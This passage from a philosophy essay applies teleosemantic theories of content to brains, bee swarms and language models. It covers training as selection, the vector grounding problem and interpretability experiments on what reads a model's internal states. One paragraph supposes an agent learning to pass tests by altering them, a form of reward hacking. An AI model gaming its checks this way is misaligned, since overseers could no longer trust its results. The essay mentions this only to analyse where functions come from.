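Butlin gives an example in which it is unclear whether the consumer's response belongs to a part or to the whole. When people choose what to do, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, can represent how rewarding the possible outcomes would be. Other activity represents which actions lead to which outcomes. The brain combines these representations to estimate the value of each action, and the person performs the action with the highest value.

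Suppose that an apple is worth 6 and a bag of nuts 10. Reaching left gets the apple with probability 0.9, and reaching right gets the nuts with probability 0.5. The values of the actions are

left: 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

right: 0.5 × 10 = 5.0

so the person reaches left.

Butlin's condition requires the mechanism that is sensitive to a signal to be separate from the mechanism that generates the behaviour the signal causes. Whether the same brain activity meets this condition can depend on what counts as the behaviour. If the behaviour is calculating the two values, the condition may not be met, because the same mechanism probably both takes in the 6 and the 10 and produces the 5.4 and the 5.0. If the behaviour is reaching left, the condition is met, because one mechanism selects the action and another, which includes the motor cortex and the muscles, carries it out.

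Butlin suggests that we should prefer whichever description is more useful for explanation in general, and he counts the second description's fit with his condition in its favour. The activity could fail the condition and still represent something, since he offers the condition only as sufficient. The two descriptions may also be less opposed than they look. The calculation is useful only if the apple and the nuts are about as rewarding as the signals represent them to be, so we have to mention the person's choices and their results to say what the calculation is for. A part of the brain can therefore be the immediate consumer of the signal even though that part's function depends on what the whole person does.

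### A honeybee colony as a reader

The same question arises for a honeybee colony, whose parts are themselves animals. Biologists disagree about whether to regard a colony as a group of organisms or as a single "superorganism", and Artiga observes that teleosemantics can describe its signals either way. If the colony is a group, one bee dances and other bees read the dance. If it is a single organism, the dance is an internal signal, much like one between two neurons.

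We gain little by counting the colony as a further reader of an ordinary dance about nectar, because each bee that follows the dance can fly to the flowers alone, and the colony's food is the total of what the bees bring back. The choice of a new home is a better case for treating the swarm as a reader. Scouts dance for the sites they have found, and the swarm leaves once enough scouts have gathered at one of them. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* (Pacheco, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2015) studies a general model of such behaviour, in which success requires a minimum number of participants, and reports that this behaviour occurs in bacteria, social insects and humans.

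No single bee can move the swarm, and no bee needs to compare all the sites. The swarm can also choose better than its members. Suppose that five scouts each judge correctly which of two sites is better with probability 0.7, that their errors are independent, and that the majority decides. This simplifies what real swarms do, but the chance of a correct choice is then

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

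The bees' interests are also closely tied together. Most workers never reproduce, so they pass on their genes mainly through the success of the colony, much as neurons do through the success of the animal. Many other groups are less unified. Pacheco and colleagues' model allows for loners and cheaters. In a group with many of these, each member's rewards would often not match the group's success. A swarm is therefore a fairly good example of a collective reader, and a much better one than a group of people who happen to want the same thing for an afternoon.

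### Conditions for a reader made of readers

These cases suggest three conditions for a collection of parts to be a system-level reader of a signal:

1. There is a loop through the world. Conditions outside the system affect some of its parts, signals pass between the parts, and the result is an action that changes the system's situation.
2. Selection or learning has preserved the parts' ways of responding because of what they achieved together.
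3. What the whole system does depends on the signal, so that different signals lead to different responses that suit different conditions.

The first comes from Cao, who requires groups of neurons to "close the loop" in this way. The second comes from the chain and from the conflict between a neuron's rewards. The third excludes signals that the system contains but does not use.

| | Loop through the world | Preserved for joint results | Response depends on the signal |
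|---|---|---|---|
| A frog and the signal to its tongue | yes | yes | yes |
| A swarm and its scouts' dances | yes | yes | yes |
| A crowd leaving a burning theatre when someone shouts "fire" | yes | no | yes |
| An animal and brain activity that only an experimenter can use | yes | yes | no |

The crowd shows why the second condition is needed. Its members move together and would not have moved without the shout. But although the crowd contains hundreds of readers, it is not itself another reader, because nothing has shaped its members' responses to produce a collective result. A fire brigade that has trained together comes closer to meeting the condition.

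A person who becomes completely paralysed can no longer act on what they see, but they still see. The first condition therefore requires the loop to have been part of the Normal conditions under which the system's parts acquired their functions, even if it is broken now. For the same reason, a memory that an animal never acts on can still be about the world, if the memory system has the function of storing things for use in action and the memory would have changed what the animal did had the occasion arisen.

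The third condition has to require different responses for different conditions. Otherwise, a frog's heartbeat could count as a signal about flies, since the frog couldn't catch flies if its heart stopped. The heartbeat keeps the whole system going, whereas the signal to the tongue directs the tongue to a particular place.

These conditions do not solve the liberality problem. The hypothalamus and the kidneys seem to meet them too, if we count the state of the blood as part of the world. The conditions are better suited to locating the reader once we have some other reason to think that a signal is a representation. They also allow for borderline cases, because selection for joint results and dependence on a signal both come in degrees. Planer and Godfrey-Smith accept that communication in general has borderline cases, and they think neural activity only partly fits the sender-receiver model,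 since neurons also create new patterns instead of just passing signals on.

### Whether the contents add up

In the two-sender game, the contents of the two signals combine to give the content of the pair. Red means "S1 or S2" and blue means "S1 or S3". Both are true only in S1, which is what the pair means to the receiver. The pair is true only if both signals are true, so if each sender is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the pair is right 81 per cent of the time.

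The other cases follow different rules. In a chain, every signal has the same content as the one before it, so content doesn't accumulate. In a vote among scouts, the swarm can be right when two of its five scouts are wrong, so its verdict is not the combination of all their reports. Some signals that go back to an earlier stage specify what that stage should look for or how large its error was. These signals help produce the animal's response to the world but are not part of what that response is about.

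We therefore can't, in general, work out the content for the whole from the contents of the parts alone. We also have to know how the system combines the signals and what its response needs to succeed. In the chain, the whole even explains the content of a part, since the intermediary's input is about S1 only because the success of the whole chain depends on S1. This isn't circular, because we can describe that success in terms of food or survival without first saying what any signal means.

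If this is right, Cao is correct that signals between neurons are about the world only because of what the whole organism does, but the organism as a whole need not read a signal for it to be about the world. A neuron in the middle of a chain can receive a signal about a fly, as Artiga's view allows, provided that its way of responding has survived because it helped frogs catch flies.

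## How selection, learning, design and training give a mechanism a function

Most teleosemantic theories hold that a mechanism's function depends on its history. If evolution were the only source of functions, it would be hard to explain how people can think about traffic lights, since recognising them didn't help anyone's ancestors survive. Language models would represent nothing, because they have no biological ancestors.

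### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys him as he walks through a swamp, and that by chance other matter in the swamp forms a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This "Swampman" goes home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers. Nothing selected his internal states, so on a selected-effect theory they have no functions and mean nothing. Critics find it absurd to deny that a creature who behaves exactly like Davidson has beliefs.

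One reply is to accept the verdict and try to make it less surprising. Swampman greets Davidson's friends by name, but he has never met them, so he can't be remembering them. Perhaps his other states also lack the content that Davidson's had. This reply is more convincing for memory than for perception. If a branch falls towards Swampman and he ducks, it is hard to believe that nothing in him represents the branch.

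Millikan, Neander and Papineau have all replied that the Swampman case doesn't matter, because teleosemantics is a theory about real creatures. Papineau compares Swampman to an imaginary liquid that behaves like water but isn't H₂O. The fact that we can imagine such a liquid doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. He grants that real Swampmen would threaten the theory, at least if there were many of them.

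Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that real creatures have been in Swampman's position. At some point a random mutation must have given an animal the first state that we would count as a representation. Suppose this state occurred when a predator was near and made the animal flee. Her offspring inherited the state and behaved as she did. In them the state had a history of selection, though a short one, so according to the theory they represented the predator and their mother did not. Peters argues that gradual evolution doesn't remove the problem, because there must have been a first representation even if it differed only slightly from what came before.

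The mutant is real, but she is less persuasive than Swampman. We want to say that Swampman has beliefs because he acts like a person with a whole mental life. Few people have a firm opinion about whether a single new detector in a primitive animal represents anything, and it doesn't seem a serious problem to say that the detector began to do so a generation later.

A third reply lets functions arise from what keeps a system going now. Shea's task functions allow this. They are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that have been stabilised by selection, by learning or by contributing to the system's persistence. If one of Swampman's states sends him to the fridge, the food helps keep him alive, and after a few meals the state has a short history of helping him survive. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would not immediately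 have settled content. So this reply only shortens the period in which Swampman's states have no settled content. A theory that ignored history could avoid this period, but it would have the same difficulty with malfunction as Cummins's account of functions.

### Learning as selection

In *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, Garson and Papineau argue that selection inside a single brain can create functions. Suppose a rat is put in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. The rat gets food only when it eats red things, so the connection from the "red" neuron survives and the one from the "blue" neuron disappears.

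The connection survived because it caused the rat to eat, so that is now its function. On a consumer-based theory, its activity represents something edible, since eating succeeds only if the thing is edible, while on Neander's theory it represents something red. Either way, the rat has a representation that its ancestors need not have had. The consumer-based version also avoids Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period. A red plastic toy might have activated the same connection during learning, but it would not have fed the rat, so we have no reason to include toys in the content.

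Research on dopamine makes the example more realistic. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, certain neurons in the midbrain release dopamine when an animal gets a reward it did not expect. The dopamine may then strengthen the connections that were active in the rewarded behaviour.

Justine Kingsbury objects that nothing here reproduces. She thinks selection requires items that make copies of themselves, and that without this requirement functions would be everywhere. On a beach, for example, hard rocks last longer than soft ones because they are hard, but hardness is not a function of rocks. Garson and Papineau reply that connections in a brain differ from rocks in two ways:

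- They form a population, in the sense that what happens to one affects the prospects of others. One rock's erosion makes no difference to the next rock.
- Their selection can be cumulative, with later rounds building on earlier ones. In zebrafish, a nerve fibre from the eye that wins a place in the brain can grow new branches and form further connections.

They consider the first difference more important. Dark wings spread among peppered moths in industrial Manchester without any obvious series of improvements, yet many people would say the wings' colour has the function of camouflage.

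### Functions that come from other functions

Millikan describes another way new things can get functions. A chameleon on a yellow background may turn a shade of yellow that no chameleon has been before. The mechanism that changes its skin color has the function of matching the skin to the background, so the new shade has the function of hiding the chameleon against that background. Millikan calls this a derived function.

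Some learning may work the same way. A dog that hears a bell before each meal comes to expect food when the bell rings. The new connection in its brain forms because two groups of neurons were active together, whether or not this helped the dog, so nothing has selected the connection for its effects. But if the learning mechanism evolved to register regularities the animal meets, the connection can have the derived function of registering that food follows the bell.

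We could say the same of the rat, whose ability to learn from rewards also evolved. Garson and Papineau answer with the example of addiction. Some drugs trigger dopamine release directly, so the brain strengthens whatever behaviour led to taking them, even if that behaviour does the person no biological good. The behaviour seems to have the function of obtaining the drug. That function can't derive from the learning mechanism's evolved function, which is to strengthen behaviour that brings real rewards. So selection within a brain can apparently create functions that don't derive from evolved ones.

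Millikan applies the idea of derived functions to artefacts too. A new kind of tin-opener that doesn't work is still for opening tins, because its maker intended it to open them. The maker's intention gets its content from the maker's own history, so the account isn't circular. But derived functions help only a little with neural networks. Developers may intend a chatbot to give true answers, but they rarely have any intention about a particular pattern of activity inside it. Meaning that comes from someone else's intentions also looks like the borrowed kind, which critics say is the only kind a computer can have.

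### Whether gradient descent is selection

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) treats language models as a test case because they are very sophisticated but did not arise through anything like evolution, development or perception. They did arise through training, which for a text-only model goes roughly like this:

1. The model starts with random weights, which are numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its units.
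2. It receives the beginning of a piece of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words). The input produces patterns of activation in layer after layer, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token.
3. A program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and calculates the loss, a number that is larger the less probable the model made the right token.
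4. The program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. The process repeats with more text.

The fourth step is gradient descent. In symbols, with w for a weight, L for the loss and η for the size of the step,

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w.

Training changes a network's weights but not its architecture, and activations last only while the model processes an input. So if training selects anything, it selects weights. An activation then has a function in the way a bee's dance does, because a mechanism with a history of selection produced it.

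We can give the rat's task to a network with two connections, one active for red things and the other for blue. The output is the weight of whichever connection is active, the right answer is 1 for edible and 0 for inedible, and the loss is the squared error. Both weights start at 0.5, and η is 0.1. For a red thing the slope is −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1, so the red weight rises to 0.6. For a blue thing the slope is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the blue weight falls to 0.4. After ten examples of each colour, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, so one connection has become strong and the other has nearly disappeared, much as in the rat.

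Selection can happen among the parts of a single network, as it did among the parts of a single rat. The two connections in this tiny network fail Garson and Papineau's population test because neither affects the other. But connections that are active at the same time share an error, so once one of them produces the right answer by itself, the error is zero and the other doesn't change. In a large network, most connections affect one another in this way.

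Training can be cumulative too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method, and then the parts that stored the memorised answers disappeared. This looks like competition between two mechanisms inside one network.

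The most obvious difference between training and evolution is that mutations are random, while gradient descent calculates which change will help. Goldstein and Levinstein call training a form of artificial selection and think this difference does not matter, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Their conclusion seems right for a different reason, since appealing to goals helps little when natural selection has none. If mutations in some species helped more often than chance would predict, its hearts would still exist because earlier hearts pumped blood. Likewise, the red connection is strong now because, when it was weaker, its activity helped produce the right answer.

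Not every weight has such a history. If a connection never affects the loss, gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value, and it persists without having a function. So we can't assume that everything in a trained network is there because of what it does. A copy of a trained model inherits the model's functions, because the copy has its weights as a result of what the original's weights did in training. A network whose random starting weights happened to match them exactly would lack those functions, as Swampman does.

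### The vector grounding problem

Even if training gives a network's states functions, those functions might concern only text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on neighbouring islands who send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts it and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered one, and its replies seem to have meaning only for the person who reads them.

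In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a language model's activations, which are long lists of numbers (vectors), could be about the world without a person to interpret them. The version published in 2026 gives two conditions, both drawn from teleosemantics. The model's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given those states the function of carrying information about those things.

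For the first condition, they point out that people write texts partly because of how the world is, so texts carry information about it. Like a language model, we know about quarks and ancient cities only indirectly, though we also have direct contact with many other things. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a difficulty for accounts that rely on such indirect connections, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. A model may get information about general facts more easily, since texts would not so often call Paris the capital of France if it weren't.

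The second condition is harder to meet, because a mechanism gets a function that involves the world only if success in training depends on the world. The kinds of training that developers use differ in this respect.

| Training | What counts as success | When success and the facts come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | matching the text | when the text repeats a mistake |
| Human preferences | an answer that people prefer | when a false answer is convincing |
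| Results of actions | an outcome that someone or something measures | when the measurement is faulty |

### Prediction

Butlin argued in 2021 that prediction is a task within language, so a model that learns only to predict has no functions that involve the world. He has since changed his view, but Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees with the earlier one. Grindrod points out that a model could learn to predict sentences in an artificial language whose words refer to nothing.

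That example shows that prediction doesn't have to involve the world, but real texts differ from his artificial ones because the world helped to shape them. A clearer test is what happens when the texts are wrong. Suppose that 70 out of 100 texts complete a sentence with a popular mistake and 30 complete it with the truth. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of

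−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61,

whereas a model that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 and the mistake 0.1 has an average loss of

−0.7 ln 0.1 − 0.3 ln 0.9 ≈ 1.64.

Gradient descent would therefore move the second model away from the truth. On Millikan's approach, this suggests that the states behind such predictions are about what people write. The facts play a less direct part in the explanation, as the earth's magnetic field does for the bacteria.

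Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means to predicting text. A model that has to predict sentences in a physics textbook would do better if it had some grasp of physics. Their main example is a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. It developed states that match the position on the board, and changing these states changes its predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a Brains Blog post about their finished paper, also think that prediction alone may be enough in such restricted domains, though they are more tentative.

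The Othello states seem to have the function of tracking the board position, since legal moves depend on it. But the list of moves determines the position, so we could also say that the states track a complicated property of the list. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of such games are a kind of grammar. The example shows that a model can represent more than which tokens tend to follow which, but it is weaker evidence that a model can represent anything that its texts don't determine.

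Researchers have found maps of colours, places and dates inside language models. For example, a model's states may be arranged in the same way as cities on the earth. Williams argues that such matches are easy to find, and that they contribute to content only if the model uses them in a way that explains its success at a task. The tasks of text-only models seem to concern text, but Williams still thinks some of these models may represent the world.

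In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) go further and argue that language models produce meaning without representing an external world. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains the meaning of a sentence by what follows from it and by the norms that speakers share. Grindrod also thinks that a model's outputs can be meaningful, because the words already belong to a language. Neither view shows that the model's internal states are about anything in the world.

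### Human preferences

Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, makes a stronger case. One aim of this training is to make answers accurate, and an answer's accuracy depends on how things are. If some states survive fine-tuning because the information they carry helps the model give true answers, they have the function of carrying that information.

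Arai and Tsugawa describe the usual method. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. If r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ that of the other, the loss is

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model's loss is about 0.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly, while a penalty keeps its probabilities from drifting too far from their values before this training.

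None of these steps checks an answer against the facts. If the raters can tell which answers are true, truth helps explain which ones they prefer, but otherwise they are just as likely to prefer a convincing mistake. So this training can supply functions that involve the world, but probably only for subjects that the raters know about or check.

Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage of training could determine whether a model has content, since models like GPT-3 already wrote impressive text before any fine-tuning. But a small amount of selection can change what something is for, and we can learn little about a mechanism's function from how impressive it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière also observe that fine-tuning has become much more important to what models can do.

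A better objection may be that many of the relevant states already exist before fine-tuning. They might survive it because they help produce true answers, or because the penalty discourages change. In the second case, they would have lasted as rocks do, and fine-tuning would not have given them a function.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without this kind of connection to the world. Perhaps they could, but what matters is whether the connection explains the success that models have actually had. Similarly, pumping blood is the function of the heart even though another organ could have done it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about the kind of connection that matters, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

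### The results of actions

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training makes those that led to a reward more probable. Suppose an agent (a model that acts by running programs or moving a robot) writes eight programs for the same task and three pass a test. Training strengthens the tendencies that produced those three. This resembles natural selection more closely than next-token prediction does, because it starts from varied attempts and keeps what worked. Success also depends on something other than matching an existing text.

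Coelho Mollo and Millière think the most interesting new cases are models that combine vision, language and action, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Developers train these models on images, language, information about the robot's body and records of its movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some of the models' internal states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in the right way. This is most convincing if the reward depends on the result of the action. If a robot only learns to reproduce recorded movements, success means matching the record, just as success for a language model means matching the text. Results in the world then affect training mainly because someone chose recordings in which the robot succeeded.

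Training can also reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent can pass a test by altering it, training may strengthen that behaviour, much as the brain in addiction strengthens whatever releases dopamine. The agent's states would then have the function of producing a passing result, whatever its makers intended. On a theory that took functions only from makers' intentions, the agent would be malfunctioning, but that would not explain why it has those states.

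People write the texts, compare the answers and design the tests, but that doesn't show that whatever meaning these systems have comes from us. A sheepdog's states have some of their functions because shepherds kept and bred the dogs that herded well, and nobody has to interpret those states for them to be about sheep.

Because a mechanism needs a history to have a function, adding a camera or a body to a model is not enough to give its states new content. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that attaching a finished language model to a robot that carries out its commands does not by itself make the model's states about the robot's surroundings. They also ask what has the content in an agent that combines a model with a memory, a search engine and other tools. If developers trained the model before connecting it to the rest, its states already have whatever functions that training gave them.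 The combination has no joint history at first, and can acquire one only if further training or selection preserves the way its parts work together.

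## What reads the internal states and the output of a language model

Training may give the parts of a language model functions, but on a consumer-based theory an internal state is a representation only if something also reads it. The possible readers range from a single unit inside the model to the person who reads the model's answer.

### How information moves through a transformer

Today's large language models are built on a design called the transformer. For each token in a text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. At first these numbers encode little more than which token it is. The model then passes them through a series of layers, and each layer adds something. Roughly,

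stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward units.

An attention head brings in information from earlier tokens. In "The cat sat", a head working on "sat" might copy in information about "cat". A feed-forward unit works on one token at a time. It calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, depending on the result, adds its own pattern to the stream. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the stream after the last layer.

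Attention heads and units are low-level readers, and each is also a producer for the layers after it. During a single pass through the layers, no part receives a signal from a later layer, so we avoid the problem of two brain areas that send signals to each other. But signals in the residual stream aren't directed to a particular component. Any component in a later layer could respond to them, so we have to find out which ones do.

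A unit can also ignore much of what is there. Suppose that the stream contains just two numbers, 3 and 5, and a unit gives them the weights 1 and 0. Its sum is

1 × 3 + 0 × 5 = 3.

If the 5 became 50, the unit's response would not change. A researcher who recorded the stream could read both numbers, but the unit uses only the first.

### What a probe can decode

To find out what information a model's activations carry, researchers often train a probe, a smaller program that works like the decoders used on brain recordings. When researchers probed the network that learned Othello, they could tell from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

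Goldstein and Levinstein explain why a successful probe is not enough to show that the network represents the board. The activations might record only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello during its own training to work out the position. Or the network might represent the board in some other way, while the probe relies on information in the activations that the network never uses. To rule out these possibilities, researchers edited the activations so that the probe classified a black square as white. The network then predicted moves that fit the changed board.

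A similar caution applies to comparisons between models. According to the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", models develop the same internal structure as they get larger because they are all approximating one underlying reality. The evidence is that inputs which are close together in one model's activations tend to be close together in another's. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, argues that such similarities can't settle what any state represents, for the reason Fodor gave about correlations in general. It also reports a follow-up study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance similarities. Many of the earlier results disappeared when they corrected for this. The paper recommends finding out which components of a model use a state, and for what.

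### Yetman's case for representation

Some critics say that nothing inside a language model is worth calling a representation. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues described such models as stitching together sequences of words from their training texts, and others say that the models only reproduce patterns in those texts. On one reading, these critics think a language model is a huge look-up table that matches each input with a stored output.

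Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues against this view. He proposes that an internal state R of a system represents some feature if:

1. R carries information about the feature;
2. the system can exploit that information;
3. exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature; and
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

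He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient but does not claim that each is necessary. Without the fourth, representations would be everywhere. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but the person using the map does nothing related to ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

A look-up table can't answer a question that is not in it, so Yetman relies on tests with new inputs. The Othello network made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. When its developers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range, it still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time.

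His other main example is a study in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they had paired names and codes at random. They also changed all the pairs systematically, so that every code was wrong but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model had presumably never seen these pairs, yet it did about as well as before (36 per cent).

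One reply is that the table might be fuzzy. A translation program might store French words under groups of letters and give "kitty" the translation it has for "kitten", because the two words share most of their letters. Yetman answers that such groupings would themselves represent features of the input. This answer seems to concede a good deal to the critics, since a model that represented only letters and word patterns would be much like the one they describe. He leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

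His argument is effective against the simple look-up table. But new answers to new questions don't show which internal state was responsible, or what read it. Yetman recognises that researchers have to intervene on the states themselves to find that out.

Yetman also differs from most teleosemantic theorists in not requiring a representation to be capable of error or to explain success. He points out that someone who always holds their map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. This is a fair objection to a theory that ties content to present success, but not to Millikan's, because other people have long used such maps the right way round. A language model's states, however, usually have no readers except the rest of the model. If the later layers had always read a state "the wrong way round", and training had preserved this because it led to the right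 answers, then on Millikan's theory that would be the right way to read it.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

The most detailed evidence about what reads the internal states of a language model comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, starting from the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. For a theory of content, the important claim is that many parts of a model read the same signal.

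The team began by measuring how a small change in the stream at one layer would affect the end of the process, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts. In symbols,

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) is the stream after the last layer at the same token or a later one. From this they calculated a direction in the stream for every token in the model's vocabulary. The further an activation lies in the direction for "spider", the more it disposes the model, on average, to produce the word "spider" at some point. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens, and calls the activations that a few such directions can make up the J-space.

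One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. The team then swapped the spider and ant components of the activations. For example, an activation that measured 5 in the spider direction and 1 in the ant direction would now measure 1 and 5, with everything else unchanged. After this swap, the model answered 6.

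They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange changed the most probable answer to the one that fit the new intermediate step in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The spider direction might already have contained a little of the answer "8". To check this, the team compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, which suggests that later layers use "spider" to work out the number of legs.

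The next experiment bears on the difference between decoding and use. For each intermediate, such as China, the team found its typical activation pattern without using the lens. They split this pattern into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. Then they swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What the team exchanged | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
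|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part of the pattern inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant J-space components held at their original values | 6% |

A probe could presumably have found plenty of information about China in the remainder, but the later layers made little use of it for this task, except when it altered the smaller part.

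Whether later layers use a signal also depends on the task. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish and French directions. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The lens had detected "Spanish" in the activations in every case, so the signal was present even when changing it made no difference. The continuation must have depended on something else in the model that was sensitive to the language.

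The results fit a consumer-based account of error surprisingly well. After the swap, the model's state falsely represents the web-spinning animal as an ant. The later layers, which are the state's consumer, respond correctly to that state by producing the number of legs on an ant, so the error is in the state and not in how they use it. The researchers induced this error artificially, much as someone might use a bar magnet to lead a bacterium to its death, but it is still an error.

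The experiments don't settle what the state is about. We call it "spider" because the lens connects it with that word. It may represent an animal, or only the sort of thing people write near the word "spider", and either would lead to the answer 8. We need facts about the training, as well as the exchanges, to choose between them.

The evidence also has gaps. The lens can only find concepts that match a single token. In another test, the team swapped pairs of countries, months, animals or numbers in 16 kinds of question, and the answer changed as expected in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly, either because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere or because it doesn't represent them in the directions that the lens measures. Anthropic makes both the models and the method, but Neel Nanda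 of Google DeepMind, who contributed to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

### Separate mechanisms, competence and exploited relations

A thermostat's signal also affects later parts of a system. We can apply the criteria of Butlin and Cao to decide whether the parts of a language model are consumers in a more demanding sense.

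Butlin asks whether the mechanism sensitive to a signal is separate from the one that generates the behaviour. In a language model, the obvious behaviour is producing a token. Gurnee's team found that the last few layers mostly represent the token the model is about to produce, whereas the middle layers also hold concepts that the model never states. This suggests that working something out and saying it are at least roughly separate processes in the model.

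Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment that makes the division clearer. The researchers gave the model a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When they removed the France direction from late layers, the model became less likely to output "France" in both tasks. When they removed it from earlier layers, the model could still name France almost as well, but when asked for a different country, it output "France" about five times as often as before. So something in the model seems to respond to the earlier signal by suppressing a word that other mechanisms would produce.

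This case seems to meet Butlin's condition. It is less clear that the condition is met when the model finds the capital of France, because the components that respond to "France" may also be the ones that produce "Paris" in the stream. The same doubt arose about the brain's calculation of values.

Cao's criteria are harder to meet. A single feed-forward unit cannot vary how it responds, because its weights are fixed once training ends. The later layers together meet the criteria much better. When the team replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. The same signal can therefore lead to many different responses, each suited to what the signal stands for.

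But Cao also requires competence: the receiver must be able to improve its own situation by acting on signals. The later layers act only on other numbers in the stream. During training, the parts of the model share a reward, much as a frog's cells do. In ordinary use, nothing happens to the model if it gets the number of legs wrong. Good models may last longer because companies replace those that give bad answers. This is a kind of selection, but it is hard to see it as something a model achieves for itself in a conversation. On Cao's view, then, the layers of a language model are not competent readers of signals about the world, and it is doubtful whether the whole model is one.

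Shea's later account of content, based on task functions, does not require a dedicated consumer, and it fits the evidence most easily. He asks whether a system performs its task functions by exploiting a correlation or a structural match between its internal states and something else. The colour experiment suggests that a model can exploit structure, because the experiment left it only the relations between the colours to use. The China experiment shows how researchers can tell a relation the model exploits from one that merely exists. Both parts of the pattern were related to China, but the model's success depended mainly on one.

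*The Concept of Representation in ML* also says that content depends partly on the "downstream subsystems" that use a state. It draws on Shea, although he allows the use to be spread over a whole system. This helps with transformers, where we may never find a distinct component that reads "France". But it also makes the account easier to satisfy, so more depends on whether the model has a task function that involves France itself and not just texts about it.

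### From the next token to an agent

If no single part of a language model is a competent reader, perhaps some larger system is. There are at least three candidates.

The simplest reader is the final step, in which a program selects a token using the probabilities from the last layer. This step carries out an action, as a muscle does, but it is a poor reader because it applies the same rule to "Paris" and "8" and nothing that happens afterwards affects it.

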